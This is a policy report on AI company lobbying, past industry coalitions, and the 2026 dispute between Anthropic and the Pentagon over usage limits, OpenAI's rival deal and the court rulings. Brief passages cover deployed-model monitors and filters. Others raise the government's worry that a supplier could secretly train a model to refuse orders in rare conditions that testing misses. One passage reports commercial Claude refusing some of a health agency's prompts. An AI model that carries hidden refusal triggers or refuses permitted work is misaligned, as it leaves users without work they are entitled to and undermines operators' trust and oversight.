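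Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, says lobbying by AI companies led the government to prefer soft signals over enforceable rules, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. She also says the industry had a good quarter apart from a bad loss on preemption in Congress. She may be right about the effect of lobbying, but Congress fails to act on most issues, including many where nobody spends much, so the absence of an AI law is weak evidence that lobbying prevented one.

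Lobbying disclosures don't show how much a company spends on AI safety policy, because companies report one total for everything they lobby on. Nvidia's total covers 6G networks and quantum computing, and Anthropic's covers children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company can list a bill without revealing whether it supports or opposes each part of it.

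These filings also omit a lot of influence. The totals that OpenAI and Anthropic report exclude lobbying in state capitals, spending on elections, and grants to universities or think tanks. Nvidia's total does include state lobbying, because it uses the tax code's definition of lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues note that many lawyers, engineers and other specialists who work on regulation don't have to register as lobbyists. A briefing by a lab's safety researchers to an agency about their test results may affect policy more than a paid lobbyist's visit to Congress, but it might add nothing to the reported total.

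### How AI companies use their access

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who had watched companies try to influence policy, since much of this happens in private. They conducted the 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

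| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, host dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
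| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund candidates, offer speaking engagements | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

The interviewees disagreed about how much the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs mattered. Some expected it to matter more once there were AI rules to interpret.

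These counts show how many interviews raised each mechanism as important, not how much it changed policy. The researchers recruited a small sample, partly through convenience and referrals, and contacted nobody who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The prepared table may have reminded people of mechanisms they wouldn't have named unprompted. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and the federal moratorium, when there was much less AI policy to influence.

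One expert at a technical research organisation said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to industry. This suggests that a lab gains more from persuading its rivals to ask for the same policy than from lobbying harder on its own. It also suggests that a single dissenting lab could have some influence by making it harder for a trade association to claim that the whole industry agrees.

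Agenda-setting is probably the easiest mechanism for a company to use alone. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy as an example, and one interviewee thought that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. The interviewees worried that lawmakers might therefore settle for what companies already do. But a voluntary policy can also show that a rule is practical, which makes it harder for other companies to call the rule impossible.

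The interviews offer little support for the idea that labs mainly want regulation to keep out competitors. Most experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed AI policy as a way to affect competition, and one of those dismissed barriers to entry as irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that labs weren't yet seeking such barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products, a reason that no longer applies. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, so it is worth checking what a lab asks for in a bill as well as what it says about regulation in general.

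Europe offers a larger test because the EU passed a broad AI law. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Companies tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models.

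The French start-up Mistral is the clearest example of lobbying by a single company. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The final law kept duties for general-purpose models but made them lighter for many open-source ones. Mistral may have helped to win those lighter duties, but the French government had its own reasons for protecting a national champion, and a company can look more powerful than it is when its interests match its government's.

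Lobbying continued after the EU adopted the AI Act. The Commission then had experts draw up a code of practice for general-purpose models, with companies taking part. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), cite reporting that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights became optional. They also read 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters, looking for 27 ways companies might capture regulation, and found 249 instances.

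Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs. Their figure of 249 counts what journalists wrote about, not policies that companies changed. One of the two most common categories covers alleged violations and contested readings of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that breaks copyright law may be avoiding regulation, but it hasn't necessarily influenced a legislature.

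Tran and colleagues didn't test whether agencies adopted the requests in the AI comments, and the research they review on other subjects has mixed results. Yackee and colleagues found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. Later studies that used computers to analyse large numbers of comments found weak links at best between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Love thinks that agencies cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to make the rule easier to defend in court. A study of AI companies' influence would therefore have to compare their requests with the rules governments later adopted, rather than rely on citations.

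### When companies unite

Industry consensus doesn't guarantee a policy change, though it may impress officials. In 1999, a telecommunications company and two trade associations recruited a junior congressman to help abolish a 3% federal tax on phone service. Nearly 100 groups backed the idea, including consumer organisations, and nobody organised against it. Baumgartner and colleagues present it as a proposal that failed despite seeming to have every advantage. As the economy declined, Congress lost interest in tax cuts that weren't part of the president's agenda.

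In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith studied laws passed after the Second World War and found that a united business community loses legislative battles unless the public is on its side. He argues that the issues that unite companies, such as taxes, air pollution and product liability, get a lot of press attention, so voters learn where their representatives stand and legislators take more care to please voters. He also argues that corporations gain the most by working with organisations such as think tanks to change what the public wants.

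Smith studied American business as a whole, so his result may not apply to an alliance of five labs on a technical question that few voters follow. If it does, a coalition for AI safety rules would do best when the public already supports the rules, which is also when a legislature might have passed them without its help. The labs could still contribute by working out the details or by making the bill seem less hostile to business.

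The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) is the best test of this strategy. Several large companies formed it in 2007 with environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They wanted Congress to pass a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Three earlier bills of this kind had failed in Senate votes from 2003 to 2008, partly because oil, gas and coal companies fought them. By the end of 2008, USCAP had 32 members.

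Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, interviewed some of those involved in the failed cap-and-trade effort for *Naming the Problem* (2013). In her account, insiders negotiated the legislation while other groups handled messages to the public. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight* (2013), the plan counted on business members to deliver Republican votes because Democrats from states with fossil-fuel reserves reliably voted against carbon limits.

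It worked in the House, where the bill passed in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In the Senate, supporters never got the 60 votes they needed, and the Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 without bringing the bill to the floor.

Skocpol blames USCAP's strategy of bargaining with insiders while neglecting to build support among voters. A rebuttal in Grist denied that this was the main problem. Eric Pooley, a vice president at the Environmental Defense Fund, thought the plan was sound but badly carried out. His organization belonged to the coalition, so he had an obvious interest in saying so. A reply in Grist argued that 2009–10 had not been a near miss and that legislators would act only under pressure from citizens in their own districts and states. Another Grist article put more weight on changes in the Republican Party, where business no longer had the most influence.

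That last explanation seems the most damaging to the coalition model. If businesses couldn't deliver Republican votes, adding more of them to USCAP wouldn't have helped much. USCAP still seems to have achieved something by uniting companies and environmental groups behind a detailed plan, which the House largely adopted. But Democrats had a large majority there, so the House vote doesn't show that the coalition was necessary.

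A coalition of AI labs that wants a federal safety law would face the same Senate rule under worse conditions. The carbon bill had a president who wanted to sign it and nearly 60 Democratic senators. Democrats won at least 56 seats in November 2026, and Trump can veto anything they pass. Getting more labs to sign a letter would hardly improve a bill's chances unless those labs also brought Republican votes.

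In other ways an AI bill should be easier to pass than a carbon cap. A cap would have raised energy prices and threatened jobs in coal states, which gave many senators local reasons to oppose it. A law that requires testing by a handful of very large developers has no direct cost for most voters. The labs can also pursue state laws instead of going through Congress, because a state such as California can pass a law that covers most of the companies that matter.

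USCAP's members wanted a carbon cap, but much of the fossil-fuel industry fought it, so legislators heard from business on both sides. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI can agree on a federal rule and still face opposition from Meta or the investors who fund Leading the Future.

### When one company changes sides

DuPont's decision to abandon chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a more hopeful precedent, because a dominant company eventually asked for stricter rules than governments had agreed to. DuPont had invented CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, foam packaging and electronics, and was the world's largest producer. In 1974, scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978.

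DuPont then resisted further limits for years, leading the industry's opposition and setting up a group for that purpose. In a 1986 statement, the company said it had thought there was time to wait for the science because the theory predicted that any ozone loss would be gradual.

DuPont began to change its position that same year, when it backed international limits. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required a 50% cut in CFCs over roughly a decade. In March 1988, a scientific report found that CFCs were probably responsible for a 2.3% thinning of the ozone layer between 1969 and 1986. About a week later, DuPont's chairman told senators that the company would stop making the chemicals. He gave no date (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*), but a DuPont manager later set the turn of the century as the goal (Glas, in *Du Pont's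 position on CFCs*).

So governments had decided to halve CFC production before DuPont offered to end it. The company's support could still help, because by August 1988 only the United States, Mexico and several smaller countries had formally ratified the treaty. DuPont was urging the others to hurry, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a full phase-out by 2000. They had read the same ozone report as DuPont, so the company doesn't deserve all the credit, but the consent of the largest CFC producer must have made a total ban look more practical. The treaty has since stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

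Critics think DuPont mostly saw a business opportunity. *Du Pont*, a case study from Greenpeace, quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the industry backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and a phase-out would let companies sell newer, more profitable compounds. DuPont led the development of these compounds. By the end of 1989, its researchers had filed 20 patents on refrigerants called HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer. It introduced its first HFC products in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994, according to the trade publication ACHR News.

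DuPont's decision may have been a good bet, as a chemical industry analyst said at the time, but it was riskier than the critics imply. Those patent filings had accumulated nearly two years after the announcement, and at the time of the decision company officials thought that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. DuPont was risking a business it already dominated on products that weren't ready. Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the company also faced strong competition from Japan and elsewhere for a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

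The profit motive and the scientific evidence probably both mattered. A company that expects to lead the market for substitutes has less reason to dispute evidence that its old product is harmful. This is close to what Kennard's model predicts for a firm that can comply much more cheaply than its rivals. DuPont's example is therefore less encouraging for companies without a substitute to sell. Even with a substitute in prospect, DuPont wavered for nearly two decades before its 1988 decision, according to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026).

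Like DuPont's, OpenAI's change of position in September 2026 followed alarming news about the company's own product, in this case the Hugging Face break-in, and came after legislators had begun to act. But there are big differences between CFCs and frontier models. Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe. DuPont could replace CFCs with chemicals that did the same job, but a lab that supported a ban on its most capable models would have no equally capable safe version to sell instead. A lab may benefit from a law that requires safety measures it has already built, but labs publish many of their safety policies, so a rival can copy the basic procedures without buying a licence.

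When DuPont gave up CFCs, a treaty was also already due to halve their output, so its customers couldn't count on buying them from its rivals for long. If one of the five main frontier labs stopped selling a model, no treaty would keep its customers from going to the other four.

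## Contract disputes between AI developers and the Pentagon

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon lost Google as an AI supplier over ethical objections in 2018 and replaced it. Google had supplied image-recognition technology for Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence, beginning with software that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying the company shouldn't be in the business of war, and roughly a dozen resigned.

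In June 2018, Google told its staff it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the next year. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but it still offered to work with the military on cybersecurity, training and other tasks. Leaving cost Google little. It had told employees the contract was worth $9 million, less than a ten-thousandth of its 2018 revenue, although leaked emails suggested the work could have grown much larger.

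Project Maven continued after the protest led Google to withdraw, and there is little sign that the protest changed what the Pentagon did. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the work, and its Maven Smart System became a standard tool for finding and choosing targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google dropped the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses a year earlier. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI platform that the Pentagon launched for its staff in December 2025.

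Pentagon officials criticised Google for leaving one project, but they didn't try to stop other agencies or contractors from using its products. Anthropic later tried to keep selling to the Pentagon while limiting what the Pentagon did with the product, which was harder than leaving.

### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Anthropic started working towards government security approvals in 2023, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) from its later lawsuit. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir to put its Claude models on classified systems. It also trained special versions called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. These versions were less likely than the public model to refuse tasks such as handling classified documents or analysing threats. By February 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on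 the Pentagon's classified networks.

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling. Spread evenly, the full amount would have paid Anthropic $100 million a year. The company's annualized revenue was then $4 billion to $5 billion, and by February 2026 the company put it at $14 billion. The agreement was therefore worth at most about 2.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the start and about 0.7% when the dispute escalated.

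Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the military, letting the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, which it did not allow ordinary customers to do. It still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about these two limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

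Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores, so Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the rules.

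The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, describes Anthropic as having more control than the court's version does. His account, based partly on private sources, includes filters that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. The court's version is better supported because it rests on sworn evidence that the government didn't rebut, but that evidence came from Anthropic, which by then had good reason to play down its control.

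### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. It then extended the demand to every existing and future use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which became known as its red lines.

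On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy that required the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, Defense One (2026) reported. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to the new policy.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's reasons the following month (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy, without a warrant, detailed records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with. Each record reveals little, and analysts could never read them all, but a powerful model could combine them into full pictures of the lives of millions of people. A contract clause that allows all lawful uses would therefore allow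 this surveillance.

This reasoning is awkward because Amodei was admitting that the practice he wanted to forbid was legal. He wanted a contract to impose a limit that Congress hadn't. He seems to have recognised this, since in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) he also argued that Congress should set limits itself. But a company can decline to sell something even when the buyer's intended use is legal.

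Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because he didn't think current models were reliable enough. Anthropic had never trained or tested Claude for this work, and a language model can give two different answers to the same prompt. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to US defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but he says it didn't accept.

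Better models could eventually remove the need for the red line on autonomous weapons, but probably not the one on mass surveillance. They would make surveillance more effective, which was Amodei's original worry, although Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

From December until 4 March, Amodei traded emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They may have come close to a deal. Michael wanted the Pentagon to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", according to thezvi. Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate.

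thezvi reports that by the end, the two sides had probably settled the wording on weapons. Anthropic had also offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main US law on spying for foreign intelligence. They still disagreed about bulk analysis of third-party and public data on Americans, which the Pentagon insisted on and Anthropic refused. thezvi openly sides with Anthropic, so his account calls for some caution. But Michael himself wrote on 4 March that "we are very close here", which supports the idea that the gap was small.

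### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that the government, not individual tech firms, should have the final say on how the military uses AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, its unelected managers can restrict the armed forces according to their own moral views. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to help defend an ally.

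Writing exceptions in advance also posed a practical problem. Michael told Pirate Wires that he had asked Anthropic about a scenario in which hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to stop, but an AI system could shoot them down with a laser. Anthropic granted an exception. He then asked about hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, and says Anthropic conceded that this might be an exception too. Michael didn't think he could foresee every situation in which troops might need one.

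He made a similar point about Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, on a podcast quoted by SecurityWeek, doubting that a human operator could make the necessary distinctions in time. The Pentagon was developing different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, and a blanket ban on fully autonomous weapons would conflict with that work.

The military's reliance on Claude made these worries more serious. Fortune (2026) reported that contractors such as Palantir had built Claude into their systems and that removing it could take months. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in a court brief that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

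An incident in 2025 gives this argument some support. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked on a fix, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. But a similar refusal during an attack could get soldiers killed, so the Pentagon had a reason to want a model without such refusals. However, it wasn't using the version involved in the incident.

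Michael went much further in a memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later backed away from most of this in court. A Claude model doesn't change after delivery, and Anthropic can't access it. To update Claude, Anthropic must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

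A supplier could still cause trouble by refusing to deliver the next version, or by secretly training a model to refuse certain orders. Government lawyers relied on the second possibility, and testing might well miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But any AI supplier could do either, including one that had signed the "all lawful uses" clause. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so its only remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular couldn't be trusted.

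The missile examples are also weaker than they sound. By Michael's own account, Anthropic kept agreeing to exceptions, and in February it said publicly that the military could use Claude for missile defence. The two sides really disagreed about who got to give permission. The democratic argument is much stronger on that point, and it gives the Pentagon an excellent reason to buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

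### Whether Anthropic objected to military operations

In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". In his Pentagon memo, however, Michael accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of Claude in fighting systems during active operations, even though the existing contract clearly allowed it. He later said in a sworn declaration that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor that supports military operations.

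He was probably referring to the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude had helped with it. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts Axios's report that Anthropic then contacted Palantir to raise concerns about how the military had used the model.

The district court couldn't tell from the government's documents whether the executive was concerned about the raid's morality or legality, or only about whether Claude could do the job. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. The government also didn't dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon took any action against the company.

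Amodei's first claim therefore holds up if it means that Anthropic as a company never opposed an operation. He could have been more candid, because someone senior at Anthropic seems to have asked questions about one. A supplier has good reasons to ask how its product performed, but a contractor who gets such a call just after a secret raid could reasonably take it as a complaint.

Michael's second claim, which is harder to assess, is that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Amodei outraged Michael in early December with an answer about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. If Michael's memory is accurate, Anthropic was proposing to approve some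 uses case by case during an attack.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later assurance that Anthropic had never wanted a role in operational decisions. The call would have loosened a restriction, not added one, but Anthropic could also have refused the exception. But Michael's recollection is the only evidence for the proposal, and there is no sign that anyone ever had to make such a call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

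### The ultimatum, the refusal and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. This formal finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. Anthropic said that no American company had ever received one. Hegseth suggested that he could instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires.

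Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The two remedies do conflict, because a government that seriously believed Anthropic might sabotage Claude would have no reason to force it to keep supplying Claude. But Amodei slightly overstated the point, since a military could depend on a product and distrust its maker, and the dependence would make the distrust more worrying.

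Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also promised an orderly handover if the Pentagon wanted another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

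Civilian agencies that had no part in the argument over weapons complied within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the personnel office blocked access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use it.

The formal decision was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic received his letter on the evening of 4 March, hours after Michael's optimistic email about a deal. The letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage the military's sensitive national security systems. Hegseth also made a finding at the same time under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

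Amodei told customers on 5 March that the letter did not affect the vast majority of them (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). In his reading, even a defence contractor could keep using Claude for work unrelated to its Pentagon contracts. He said Anthropic would go to court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company won against the first designation in August and lost against the second in September.

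Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that the company meant what it said, because it risked far more than the contract. Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic little, so giving it up would have given officials little evidence of how strongly the company held its views. But Hegseth had spelled out the threatened punishment two days before Amodei refused. Anthropic later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times what the contract could have paid in a year. A company suing for relief has reason to make its losses look large, but more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries.

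### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI began negotiating with the Pentagon on 25 February and reached a deal on the 27th, the same day as the orders against Anthropic. It published excerpts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new wording on 2 March after heavy criticism. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scoring. It also said its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

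Neither company has published its full contract, so a comparison has to rely on these excerpts and on what each side has said.

| Subject | OpenAI's terms | Type of limit | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | All lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols | Mostly existing law | All lawful uses except two |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Restates existing rules | No fully autonomous weapons while models are unreliable |
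| High-stakes decisions | No decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | Restates existing rules | Not one of its two exceptions |
| Americans' private data (28 February) | Must follow the Constitution and surveillance laws; no "unconstrained" monitoring | Restates existing law | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal |
| Domestic policing | Only as existing law permits | Restates existing law | Not a separate exception |
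| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data | Outright prohibition, if the words have their ordinary meaning | Much the same aim |
| Intelligence agencies (added 2 March) | No use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement | Outright exclusion | Already sold to intelligence agencies |
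| Deployment | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | Technical control | Limits rested on the contract |

The weapons clause prohibits very little. It applies only where existing rules require human control, and the relevant Pentagon directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out. Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on how the Pentagon interpreted its own policy.

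The Pentagon can also rewrite that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen the contract. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's reading.

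OpenAI relies more on technology, saying that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. The Decoder objects that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a server with no human involved. Anthropic apparently thought the restriction made no difference because such systems would use the cloud anyway. A drone that lost its connection would also lose the model, so cloud-only deployment rules out some autonomous weapons, but clearly not all.

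More importantly, running the model in the cloud lets OpenAI watch for forbidden uses and block them. Anthropic couldn't do this once it had delivered a model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters and won't supply a version without them. But it hasn't published any wording that settles whether the filters are allowed to refuse lawful requests, so nobody outside the deal can check. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that an "all lawful uses" clause would make it illegal to build in such refusals on purpose.

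If OpenAI is right about its powers, its agreement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Michael said he feared a supplier that could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic couldn't do that, but OpenAI can, since it runs the filters itself and can update them. The Pentagon may have accepted this risk because it trusted OpenAI more, which would mean it objected to Anthropic rather than to supplier control in general.

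The surveillance clause changed the most between the two versions. The first banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and tied that ban to existing law, so it did nothing about the purchased data that worried Amodei. The new wording explicitly mentions such data, which seems to go beyond current law and come close to what Anthropic had asked for.

Brad Carson, a former congressman and Army general counsel, called the amendment an improvement. He said the clause could be a welcome limit if officials applied it in good faith, but he also explained how a Pentagon lawyer acting in bad faith could get around it. Under FISA, which the clause cites, "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so searching location data the government has bought might not count. A single query might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" either, since both words suggest watching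 someone over time. A lawyer could ask the model who in Tulsa had visited a mosque and then booked a trip to New York, and argue that the contract allowed the query. Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he helps run Public First, which Anthropic funds.

OpenAI employees answered some of the critics. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, said the company wasn't looking for loopholes but admitted that much depended on the details. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, argued that critics couldn't distrust the government's reading of OpenAI's contract and still believe that Anthropic's restrictions would have held.

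She is partly right. Anthropic's limits also depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, and Anthropic was less likely to notice if it didn't. Explicit exclusions are still harder for a bad-faith lawyer to get around than a reference to existing law. Anthropic seems to have had the better wording and OpenAI the better means of enforcement, assuming the Pentagon lets OpenAI use them.

OpenAI says it can terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. That would be difficult during a war, with a customer that had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act against one supplier.

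The speed of the deal also drew complaints from inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Sam Altman conceded that he had moved too fast. In a message to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

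Anthropic may deserve some credit for the amended clause. Its refusal and Amodei's interviews drew public attention to purchased data, users pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store, and within days the Pentagon accepted wording on purchased data. But OpenAI also faced pressure from its own staff and customers. It is also strange that the Pentagon would give OpenAI what it had just refused Anthropic. Either officials changed their minds over a weekend, or they read the clause much as Carson feared, or they cared less about the restriction than about which company asked for it.

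OpenAI says that it signed partly to calm the dispute, that it told the government Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have refused alongside Anthropic and Google, which would have left the Pentagon with few good alternatives. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic. The Pentagon could therefore negotiate with both companies in the same week while only its officials knew what each had been willing to accept.

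## What the courts decided about the blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March 2026, once in California and once in Washington, because Hegseth had acted under two different statutes. It won in California, where the judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The Washington judges had much the same record but ruled against Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had only reacted to the company's refusal of a contract term.

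### Two statutes, two courts

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that computer technology the military bought on the global market might contain hidden defects. It protects national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces, against an "adversary". In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

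Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier without giving it the usual chance to respond in advance. Congress instead required checks within the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do, and explain this to congressional committees.

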